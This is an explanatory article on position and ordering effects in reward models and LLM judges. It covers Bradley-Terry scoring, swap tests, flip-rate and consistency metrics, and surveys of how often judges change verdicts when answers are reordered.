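# Position and ordering effects in reward models and LLM judges

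## What are learned evaluators, and what is a position effect?

Learned evaluators are trained models that score or compare the outputs of other models. They stand in for human raters, who are slow and expensive, on tasks such as deciding which of two chatbot answers is better or whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Developers use learned evaluators to train and rank models, and to choose which of several answers a user gets.

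The two main kinds of learned evaluator are reward models and LLM judges. A reward model assigns a number to a response. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that is given grading instructions and writes its verdict as text. Both can show a position effect, meaning that their verdicts depend on where something appears, such as which of two answers comes first in the prompt.

### How a reward model learns to score

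Training starts from pairs. People, or another model, look at a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Nobody supplies a target score for either response, only the winner. To get from winners to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength p, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, gives the usual form:

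P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the model to minimize −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the whole dataset. If the response that people chose leads by one point, this loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the model's weights more strongly. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 means little without another response's score to compare it with.

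A reward model is usually built on an ordinary language model, which processes text from left to right and computes an internal vector at each token (a word or piece of a word). A small added layer converts the last token's vector into the score. That vector can draw on all the text before it, so the score applies to the whole response.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven standard reward models and compared pairs of responses using the outputs halfway through each response. The better response scored higher in 48% to 60% of pairs, which is close to chance, compared with 84% to 94% when using the outputs at the last token. This doesn't show that the models ignore the first half of a response. Standard training doesn't constrain the intermediate outputs, so there is no reason to expect them to be meaningful.

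A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can catch faulty reasoning that a score for the outcome alone cannot. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey, notes that language models can reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning. Suppose a solution has four steps, and an error in the fourth cancels an error in the second. A model trained only on whether final answers are correct should give this solution a high score, but a process reward model should mark down the second step.

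A process reward model learns to score steps from labels at the end of each one, commonly −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct. Human annotators can supply these labels, but they are expensive. A cheaper method is to sample many continuations from a step and count how many reach the right answer. This measures how promising the step is, which can differ from whether it is sound. Getting a single score for the whole solution then requires combining the step scores. Lambert lists the mean, the minimum, and a weighted sum that deliberately makes position matter by favouring later steps.

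### How an LLM judge works

An LLM can act as a judge with just a prompt and no added scoring layer, though some developers train models specifically for judging. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging, in which the judge evaluates one, two or many responses at a time.

In pointwise judging, the model is prompted to grade a single response, say from 1 to 9. The prompt often includes a rubric, which lists criteria or describes what each grade means. Evaluators usually take the grade to which the model assigns the highest probability. Wang and colleagues instead averaged all the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, and got higher accuracy in 92 of 120 cases across pointwise and pairwise judging.

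In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses in one prompt and either picks the better one or scores each. Zheng and colleagues wrote a prompt of this kind for MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. It labels the responses A and B and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. It also instructs the judge not to let the order of the responses affect its decision, but all three judges tested still showed strong position bias.

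In listwise judging, the evaluator ranks several responses. Two responses have two possible orders, but five have 120, so checking every order soon becomes impractical.

Grading each response alone avoids the problem of answer order, and sometimes it works well. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single grades can miss subtle differences between two answers and may fluctuate more when the judge model changes. Comparing every pair takes many more judgments, since ten responses make 45 pairs. Which method is more accurate depends on the judge. On RewardBench, a test set of response pairs with known preferences, Wang and colleagues found that the model GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it ranked pairs and 88.0% accurate when it graded responses separately, while smaller models often did better with separate grades. A developer with a strong judge therefore has a reason to compare pairs, even though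 answer order can affect the results.

### What happens to the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It takes a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and fits the policy to the Bradley-Terry formula, with β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) in place of the score r(y). π(y) is the probability the policy gives response y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the frozen copy, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may drift from that copy. According to Lambert, most popular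 datasets for DPO and similar methods now get their labels from a strong language model, so a judge's mistaken verdict trains the policy toward the worse response. Best-of-N sampling involves no training. The model writes N responses, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

### Three kinds of position effect

Papers use the phrase "position bias" for several things that touch different evaluators and call for different tests. Most often it means the effect of answer order. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compares an answer from GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, with one from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot:

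> GPT-3.5's answer first, Vicuna's second: GPT-4 picks GPT-3.5's answer.
>
> Vicuna's answer first, GPT-3.5's second: GPT-4 picks Vicuna's answer.

A position effect can occur only when a judge's prompt contains two or more answers. A standard reward model scores each answer in a separate pass, so the answers have no order.

The order of options or criteria can matter even when there is just one response to grade. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat a rubric as a multiple-choice question. The judge has to pick one score from a list, and its picks can lean toward the top or the bottom of that list. An invented case:

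The same summary gets a 3 when the rubric lists the scores as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a 4 when the rubric lists them as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.

Order can also matter when a judge grades several criteria in one prompt. The grade for fluency may depend on whether fluency comes before or after coherence. Reward models can be affected too if the text they score contains a list of options. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct answer through positions A to D. Any change in verdict that comes from the order of answers, options, criteria or scores can be called an "order effect".

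A within-response position effect concerns the text of a single response. The content stays the same and its place changes, as in this second invented case:

A response that opens with a warning never to mix bleach and ammonia, then explains how to clean a drain, scores 8. The same response with the warning in the last sentence scores 6.

Any evaluator that reads a whole response, including a reward model, could be affected by where a sentence appears in it. This effect is harder to study than the effect of answer order, because moving a sentence usually changes something else about the text. A "therefore" can end up before its reasons, and a pronoun can end up without a clear referent. If an evaluator gives the altered text a lower score, it may be responding to worse writing rather than to the sentence's position.

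### When unequal weight is a bias

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change either answer, so it should never change the winner. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) states this requirement as J(Q, A, B) = −J(Q, B, A), where J(Q, A, B) is the verdict on question Q when A comes first. The verdict is +1 if the first answer wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 for a tie.

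One violation could be due to chance, since a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. But *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that chance does not account for position bias in LLM judges. A judge can also be consistent across repeated runs and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small open model Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all the judges, 0.992, but was also among the most biased by position, because it kept picking the response in the same place.

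A systematic preference for one position is an error even when the two answers are equally good. Neither verdict on a single such pair is wrong, and Zheng and colleagues note that people could not always tell the answers in their own test pairs apart. But if a judge picks the first answer in a hundred such pairs, and one model's answers always come first, that model gets a hundred wins only because of its position.

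The same reasoning applies to score options. A grade of 5 has the same description wherever it appears in the rubric, so the order of the list should make no difference. The order of criteria shouldn't matter either, unless the prompt writer has said that the most important ones come first.

There is no such symmetry inside a response. If someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol, a response that gives the number in the first sentence may be better than one that gives it in the fifth. A conclusion may deserve extra weight because the reader will act on it. The early steps of a proof may deserve more weight because an early error can ruin every step that follows. The right weighting depends on the task, so unequal weights on the opening and the ending are not by themselves evidence of a fault. The test is whether the evaluator departs from what careful readers would want.

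Fein and colleagues faced the same difficulty with another bias, the preference for longer responses. They held correctness fixed and required only that length alone not raise a wrong answer above a right one, so a reward model could still take length into account. Applied to position, this requirement means that moving a sentence should not by itself put a wrong response ahead of a right one. An evaluator can meet it and still give a modest bonus for leading with the answer, if readers prefer that.

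Ordinary preference labels are not enough to establish what careful readers want, because people show position effects too, as Zheng and colleagues note, and hurried raters may skim. A reward model trained on the choices of raters who stopped after the first paragraph could predict those choices very well and still be biased, because a careful reader would have read to the end.

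## How can a position effect be told apart from quality and from noise?

Answer order is the easiest position effect to test. In a swap test, a judge compares answers A and B with A first, then compares them again with B first, under the same instructions. If the same answer wins both times, the order didn't decide the verdict. If each answer wins once, the cause could be the order or chance, and the swap alone can't show which.

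### Scoring a swap test

Shi and Ma, who ran the test on 15 judges, score it with three measures. Position consistency (PC) is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders:

PC = pairs with the same winner in both orders / all valid pairs

The flip rate is 1 − PC. Neither number shows which place the judge favours. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and flips on 30 of them. On 24 it picks whichever answer comes first (primacy), and on 6 whichever comes second (recency). Preference fairness (PF) measures this lean. It starts from

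PF_raw = (recency flips × their share of all flips) − (primacy flips × their share of all flips)

and rescales the result to run from −1, where every pair flips toward the first place, to 1, where every pair flips toward the second. In the example, PF_raw is 6 × 0.2 − 24 × 0.8 = −18. The possible range is −100 to 100, so PF is −0.18. The formula is simpler than it looks, since the two products always reduce to recency flips minus primacy flips. PF is that difference divided by the number of pairs.

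A judge that flipped on only 18 pairs, always toward the first place, would also get −0.18. Both judges give 59% of their verdicts to the first place, but the one in the original example flips more often and has only a partial lean toward it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in multiple-choice tests, where a model may favour certain option letters. A common bias score for these tests is the spread in how often the model picks each letter. If every option appears equally often in every position, this score equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness of the answers that flip. Ok and colleagues recommend reporting both factors alongside accuracy, because a model can also stick to the same wrong answer in every order.

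Repetition stability (RS) is the measure of noise. The judge gets the identical prompt several times, and

RS = average over prompts of (count of the most frequent verdict / number of runs)

Shi and Ma ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's random sampling on. Capable judges generally scored above 0.85.

RS and PC are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. With three runs and two possible verdicts, a prompt's RS can only be 1 or 2/3. GPT-4 had an RS of 0.97 and a PC of 0.82 on MT-Bench. That RS means that about 9% of prompts produced a split verdict. Two randomly chosen runs of the same prompt therefore gave different verdicts about 6% of the time, compared with 18% when the order was swapped. This is still a clear order effect, but a smaller one than comparing 3% (1 − RS) with 18% would suggest.

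PC is also unreliable when it is computed from too few valid verdicts. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a PC of 0.92 on DevBench, a software-development benchmark, but failed to return a usable verdict 96% of the time.

For three or more answers, Shi and Ma rotate the list so that each answer appears in each position once. With three answers, this takes three prompts instead of the six needed to cover every possible order.

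### Adding an order term

Statisticians met this problem long before language models. In a taste test, a sample may win because the taster tries it first, and in sport the home team has an advantage. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the solution that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977, which multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant γ:

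P(A beats B, with A first) = γ·p(A) / (γ·p(A) + p(B))

Write s for the difference between the two answers' scores and b for the logarithm of γ, and the model becomes

P(A wins when first) = sigmoid(s + b)

P(A wins when second) = sigmoid(s − b)

A positive b favours the first position and a negative b favours the second. In this example, s = 0.5, a modest quality advantage for A, and b = 0.8. The table compares a judge with these values to one that has no order effect, assuming each verdict is an independent random draw.

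| | b = 0.8 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins when first | 79% | 62% |
| A wins when second | 43% | 62% |
| Two verdicts in opposite orders disagree | 54% | 47% |
| Two verdicts in the same order disagree | 41% | 47% |

The 54% flip rate is the chance that A wins only when first (0.79 × 0.57) plus the chance that A wins only when second (0.21 × 0.43). A judge with no order effect would still flip on 47% of such pairs, just because it is unsure. A flip rate therefore needs to be compared with a baseline. The same judge changes its answer 41% of the time when it reads the identical prompt again, averaged over the two orders. The excess of 13 points equals the square of the gap between A's two win rates, (0.79 − 0.43)², so it is zero when there is no order effect, however noisy the judge is.

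*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used a model to compare pairs of statements in political science replications. Replaying 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order of the statements changed 8.8% of verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another, so noise can't account for much of those changes.

Some experiments don't separate noise from order effects. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran each comparison 50 times and reported that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their question. But the order of the answers was random from run to run, so this figure includes order effects as well as noise. A judge with no noise that always picked the first answer would go against its own majority close to 50% of the time.

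The direction of the flips can also separate a position effect from noise. In the example, the judge picks the first position in both runs 45% of the time and the second position in both runs 9% of the time. With b = 0, these two outcomes would be equally common. Their ratio is e^(2b) for any value of s, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the answers. The 24 primacy flips and 6 recency flips from earlier give b = ½ · ln(24/6), or about 0.7, without any repeated prompts.

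This shortcut assumes that b is the same for every pair. If a judge leans toward the first place on some questions and the second on others, the flips cancel and the estimate is near zero. Something like this may have happened in *JEV versus LLMs*, where two studies had nearly equal flip rates, but one showed a lean toward the second statement and the other showed almost no average lean. A repeated-prompt baseline still detects such an effect because squared gaps can't cancel.

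The flip rate for a given b depends on the pairs. With s = 3 and b = 0.8, two verdicts in opposite orders disagree 12% of the time, against 9% with no order effect, so a test on such lopsided pairs could easily miss the bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own swap check, which compared a stronger Gemini model with a weaker one. The flip rate also depends on how verdicts are sampled. A judge that always returns its more probable verdict flips whenever |b| exceeds |s| and never otherwise. With b = 0.8, it would flip every time on the pair with s = 0.5 and never on a pair with s = 1.

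The position effect b can sometimes be estimated even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. Adding the three log-odds cancels the quality scores and leaves 3b. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, work out exactly which sets of comparisons allow this. It fails when one model's answers always come first against a single baseline, because a judge with b = 0.8 then gives the same results as an unbiased judge that rates the model 0.8 higher. The method also assumes that each answer has one score that holds against every opponent. Showing each pair in both orders avoids that assumption but takes twice as many runs. To avoid the second run, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trains linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to predict from one order whether a swap would change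 the verdict. The probes beat a baseline without activations on all four judges, but training them still required verdicts in both orders.

Leaving b out of the model can make a judge look worse at recognizing quality than it is. Averaging A's two win rates of 79% and 43% gives 61%, which corresponds to s = 0.43 instead of 0.5. The underestimate grows with b, because a strong order effect pushes both win rates toward 0 or 1, where a difference in quality has little effect on them. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that for nearly equal answers, the estimated sensitivity to quality is about 1 − D² times the true value, where D is how often the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus how often it picks the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity is about 36% of the true value.

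In a test on separate prompts, including position in the statistical model raised the estimated sensitivity of the judge Llama-4-Scout from 0.36 to 0.67. But the estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first answer in more than 99% of matched swaps, was zero even with position included.

### Testing position inside a single response

A reward model normally returns the same score for the same text, so noise is a smaller problem here. The hard part is changing the position of something without changing anything else. Researchers can test for a position effect by cutting text away, moving it, or making small edits in place.

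A truncation test removes part of a response and scores the rest. If cutting the last fifth lowers the score by three points and cutting the first fifth lowers it by one, the score depends more on the ending than on the opening. This difference alone doesn't establish a position effect, because openings and endings contain different things. The last line of a mathematics solution often contains the answer, so removing it should lower the score even if the evaluator weighs every position equally. If the conclusion restates the opening, cutting either one may lower the score only slightly, even when the score depends on the content they share. A variant that trains a model on the shortened responses tests whether the removed part contained anything the training needed, but doesn't measure how an evaluator weighs that part.

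Truncation also produces text of a kind that may not appear in the evaluator's training data. A reward model processes text from left to right, so its output at the halfway token is the same whether or not more text follows. Scoring the first half alone therefore gives the same midway outputs that Nikulkov found close to chance. Adding the marker that normally ends a response makes the input more like the training data, but the answer is still unfinished, and a low score may be a penalty for that.

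Relocation is the test that most closely matches the definition of a within-response position effect. The tester keeps every sentence, moves one passage, and compares the scores. The move can break pronouns and connecting words, or put a definition after the term's first use. It also always shifts other sentences. If the first sentence goes to the end, every other sentence moves up one place, and the response now opens with a sentence that wasn't written as an opening.

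Controls can reduce this problem. The passage being moved should be able to stand alone, like a safety warning. Readers who don't know the purpose of the test can rate both versions for coherence. A tester can also move a neutral sentence of the same length over the same distance and subtract its effect. If moving a warning to the end lowers the score by 2 points and moving a neutral sentence lowers it by 1.5, at most 0.5 points can be attributed to the warning's position. Lists of independent items are best suited to this test because a tester can rotate, for example, five household tips through all five places without breaking any transitions. The finding would then apply to lists, but perhaps not to arguments.

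A minimal counterfactual edit adds, removes or changes one small feature of a response without moving the response. It tests whether the evaluator reacts to that feature in that one place. To test for a position effect, the tester must make the same edit in at least two places, for example by inserting a factual error near the start of one copy and the same error near the end of another. If the early error lowers the score more, and the two versions read equally well, position is a likely reason.

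Even a small edit can change more than the feature being tested, especially when a language model does the rewriting. One remedy is to rewrite the text a second time to remove the feature, then compare the two rewrites, so that both texts reflect the rewriter's style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, used GPT-4o to produce baselines, rewrites and re-rewrites.

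### A search for biases with minimal edits

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search around such edits. Their target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open Bradley-Terry reward model that topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. A candidate bias is any textual feature that a sentence can describe, such as "ends with a question". A language model rewrites a response to add the feature while changing as little else as possible. The feature counts as a bias if it meets two criteria:

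- The reward model gives the rewritten response a higher score on average than the original.
- An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the rewritten response less than half the time, with ties counted as half.

The judge stands in for people. Without it, the search would also return features that make responses better.

The search covered 20 topics with synthetic user prompts. For each topic, six open models wrote responses, and a language model used the scores to propose features that seemed to go with high reward, which gave about 64 starting candidates. An evolutionary search then ran for five rounds. Each round tested the candidates, kept those with the best combinations of high reward and low judge preference, and used a language model to generate four variations on each one kept.

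One line of variations began with "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward model's score, and passed through "repeated or doubled words", which lowered it even more. The next variation, "extra spacing between words", raised the score, and from there the search reached triple spaces. With the same total number of candidates, five rounds of variation did better than generating all the candidates at once, though Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

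Three models rewrote the responses for the final checks, so that one rewriter's quirks wouldn't be mistaken for a bias. For long, multi-sentence bullets in TikTok ideas, for example, one rewriter's versions gained 6.4 points, while the other two rewriters' versions gained 0.3 and 1.0. Seventeen candidates, from seven of the 20 topics, reached a last test on unseen prompts. Ten passed by meeting both criteria at a significance level of 0.01, using a statistical test that required support from at least two rewriters.

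Two of the 17 concern the edges of a response. The table gives the results for the three rewriters.

| Feature | Topic | Change in reward | Judge's preference for the rewrite | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | No |
| Starts with a claim to be objective and free of political bias | Opinions on politics | +1.16, +1.33, +1.32 | 36%, 41%, 40% | Yes |

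The ending failed only because the judge didn't penalize it. The reward model clearly favored it, by 0.9 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that turns an even match into a 71% chance of winning, which is a lot for three words that add nothing to a Python answer. The criterion requires a feature that readers would dislike, and they would probably ignore this one.

Neither result shows a position effect, because Wang and colleagues compared responses with and without each phrase but didn't try the phrase in other positions. The reward model might reward "Hope this helps!" just as much in the first line, or the disclaimer in the last. Their second criterion would also tend to screen out a pure position effect. If moving a sentence makes no difference to a careful reader, a good judge should prefer the new version about half the time, so the candidate would fail, as "Hope this helps!" did. To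 find position effects, researchers would need to compare two placements of the same sentence and look for cases where the reward changes but the judge has no preference.

Such a search could probably find openings that affect the reward, at least crude ones. In a separate trial, Wang and colleagues artificially rewarded responses that began with words like "Sure" or "Certainly", and the first step of the method often identified the right feature even when heavy noise obscured the reward. It worked best when some of the sampled responses had the feature and others didn't. If every sampled response put its warning last, the method would have no variation in placement to detect.

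Results from one kind of prompt may not hold for another. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.4 points when users wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed, but lowered it by 3.7 points when they asked for a workplace email.

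## How often do LLM judges change their verdict when two answers are swapped?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that an evaluator could change which chatbot won by swapping the order of the answers. They had ChatGPT score its own answers against Vicuna-13B's on 80 questions, with a prompt that told it not to let the order affect its judgment. Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second.

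GPT-4 was a more consistent judge, and it favored the first answer rather than the second. Vicuna won 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions (46.3%), but on only four when Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot. Wang and colleagues also found that order had a large effect when GPT-4's two scores were within one point of each other on the 10-point scale, and little effect when they were three or more points apart.

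Zheng and colleagues found similar results on MT-Bench that year. On pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 picked the same winner in both orders 65% of the time and picked whichever answer came first another 30% of the time. Most of the judges they tried favoured the first answer, but this has not proved true of LLM judges in general.

### Differences between judges and between tasks

In December 2025, Shi and Ma published a much larger swap test, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with those of a fixed baseline, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, the answers came from 10 models and the baseline was human work. Each judge made every comparison in both orders, for a total of 4,800 verdicts on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench.

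On MT-Bench, the most consistent judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed their verdict on 18% of pairs, and the least consistent, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro, did so on 43%. On DevBench, the rates ranged from 11% for Llama 3.3 70B to 77% for Claude 3 Haiku, excluding the judge that rarely returned a usable verdict. A developer who had tested Claude 3 Haiku only on MT-Bench would have underestimated how often it changes its verdict on software development tasks.

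The favored position also changed with the task. On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 judges favored the second answer, though several did so only slightly. GPT-4 was almost neutral there, with a preference fairness of 0.02, but favored the first answer on DevBench (−0.13). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, where it clearly favored the second answer.

Later studies have found even sharper reversals in which position a model favours. Yagubyan reported that GPT-4o-mini gave most of its verdicts to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and looked at the 329 comparisons where its verdict depended on the order. GPT-4o-mini picked the second summary both times on 273 of them and the first both times on only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned further towards the second, picking it both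 times on 794 comparisons and the first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. Because the direction of a model's lean can change with the test set, a developer can't correct for it by looking up the direction in another paper.

Using regression, Shi and Ma found that the task, which judge was used and which models were compared all helped predict position consistency, while the lengths of the question, answers and prompt mattered very little.

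Four of the judges also compared three answers at a time. GPT-4o picked the same winner in all three arrangements for 68% of triples, compared with 76% for pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 82% to 67%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 70% to 34%. Some drop is inevitable, because a judge picking at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but only a ninth of all triples. Relative to chance, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did rather well with three answers.

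Shi and Ma describe the gap in quality between two answers as a strong influence on position bias. This is probably right, but part of the correlation they report comes from how they measure the gap. They count each flipped pair as half a win when calculating a model's win rate against the baseline, then define the gap as the distance between that win rate and 50%. If a judge flips on 40 pairs out of 100, the model's win rate is at most 80% even if it wins all the other 60, so the gap can't exceed 30 points. If the judge flips on every pair, the gap is zero, however different the answers are. Frequent flips therefore shrink the measured gap, in addition to any effect the real gap has on flips.

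The comparison between Alpaca and ChatGPT as opponents doesn't have this problem because it used the same judge for both, but it covers only 80 questions. The best further evidence comes from running the same set of judges on different benchmarks.

### Judges that repeat themselves exactly and still flip

*Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges from nine providers in the spring of 2026, using about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs from mathematics, coding and other subjects, with labels marking the objectively correct answer. Seventeen of the judges went through repeated runs as well as swaps, all at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable output each time. The table shows eight of these 17. Test-retest reliability is 1 when a judge always repeats its verdict and 0 when its verdicts agree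 no more often than chance.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
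| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Average of all 17 | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, the two judges at the top of the table, are both used by companies in production. They were the most repeatable of the 17 judges and also had the strongest position bias. In a separate test, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. At the other end, the difference was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

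A judge can give highly repeatable verdicts and still strongly favor one position, because a repeat test keeps the answers in the same order. A judge that decides close calls by position will decide them the same way every time, so it will look more reliable than a judge whose verdicts vary between runs.

This doesn't mean that stability causes bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as repeatable as Gemini 2.5 Flash and flipped less than a third as often. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable of the 17 and flipped about as often as Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, but noise could explain much of MiniMax's flipping and almost none of Qwen's.

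The lean can't be calculated from the flip rate here, or vice versa. If a judge must always name a winner and has a flip rate of 18.9%, the first answer's share can differ from 50% by at most 9.5 points, but the lean for Qwen 3 8B is twice that. The two figures come from separate runs in which the judge could also call a tie, which presumably explains the difference. The lean is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show which position a judge favours.

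The flip rates seem reliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* tested Qwen3-8B with a different prompt and found flip rates of 17.3% on MT-Bench and 37.3% on JudgeBench, within two points of the figures above. It also separates the effect of order from noise most clearly. Four small open judges, run without random sampling, changed no verdicts when they read 100 pairs twice in the same order. When the order was swapped, each judge changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

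The last column of the table helps explain how the quality gap affects flipping. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini flipped about three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. All the judges compared the same pairs, so the gap that matters must be the one each judge can detect. Order is unlikely to change the verdict if the judge can identify the correct solution, but it has more influence if the two answers look about equally good. The judges' agreement with the correct labels fits this explanation. Corrected for chance (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), agreement was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B.

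*Reliability without Validity* turned off or minimized reasoning in models capable of extended reasoning, where the provider allowed it. The GPT-5.4 figures, for example, are for a judge that answers without a separate reasoning stage.

### Near-identical stories

In April 2026, Lech Mazur, who runs a series of public benchmarks for language models, published one that tests only for this effect. He reported that the median judge changed its verdict on 45% of pairs when the answers were swapped, and that GPT-5.4 was the worst, at 66% (@LechMazur, 2026). He said he built the benchmark to shame the labs into fixing the problem, because GPT-5.4 had so often annoyed him by favouring the first text in his everyday comparisons.

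Mazur had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each make the same small edit to a short story. A judge then saw the two edited versions, but not the edit request, rated each from 1 to 7, and chose a winner, a tie or insufficient grounds to decide. According to *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on the benchmark's published files, there were 193 such pairs and 27 judges. On average, the judges picked the story shown first 63% of the time and rated a story 0.26 points higher when it came first. Mistral Large 3 leaned toward the story shown second. One pair, about a midnight bakery, had a flip rate of 87.5% across judges.

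Two versions of one story share most of their sentences, so they differ very little in quality, and even a weak preference for one position can decide the verdict. The statistical model in the previous section showed that the same bias causes many flips on close pairs and few on lopsided ones. Mazur's pairs are about as close as pairs can be, so the benchmark is good at detecting bias but doesn't reliably predict how often a judge will flip when one answer is plainly worse.

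GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 66% of Mazur's decisive pairs, but on only 11.4% of MT-Bench comparisons and 10.5% of JudgeBench pairs. The main reason is probably that the stories in Mazur's pairs are so close. Mazur also ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to high, and the prompts were different. His rate counts only "decisive" pairs, those on which the judge named a winner in both orders.

That restriction can make a cautious judge look more consistent than it is. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, at 20%, but it named a winner in both orders on only 55% of the pairs. A tie may well be the right verdict for stories this similar, so naming fewer winners isn't necessarily a defect. Still, another judge with a 20% flip rate could behave quite differently. Mazur singled out ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 as the judges that combined few flips with a reasonable number of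 decisions.

A flip rate above 50% shows that a judge favors one position, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains. If a judge favors neither position and picks the answer it prefers with probability p on each reading, it flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. GPT-5.4's 66% exceeds that limit, and so does the 78.8% that *Who Judges Matters* measured for a judge from Google's Gemma family. A judge that ignored content completely would have to pick the same position about 88% of the time to reach a 78.8% flip rate. Judges from the Llama and Qwen families flipped on 47.3% and 42.1% of the pairs, and the flip rate alone can't show whether they lean mildly toward one position or are just unsure.

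No human readers judged Mazur's stories. He said in a reply that people look less order-biased than the models and linked to research on how the order of options affects survey answers. That research concerns a different task, so it isn't known whether people would flip less often than the median judge on two nearly identical stories.

### Stronger and newer judges

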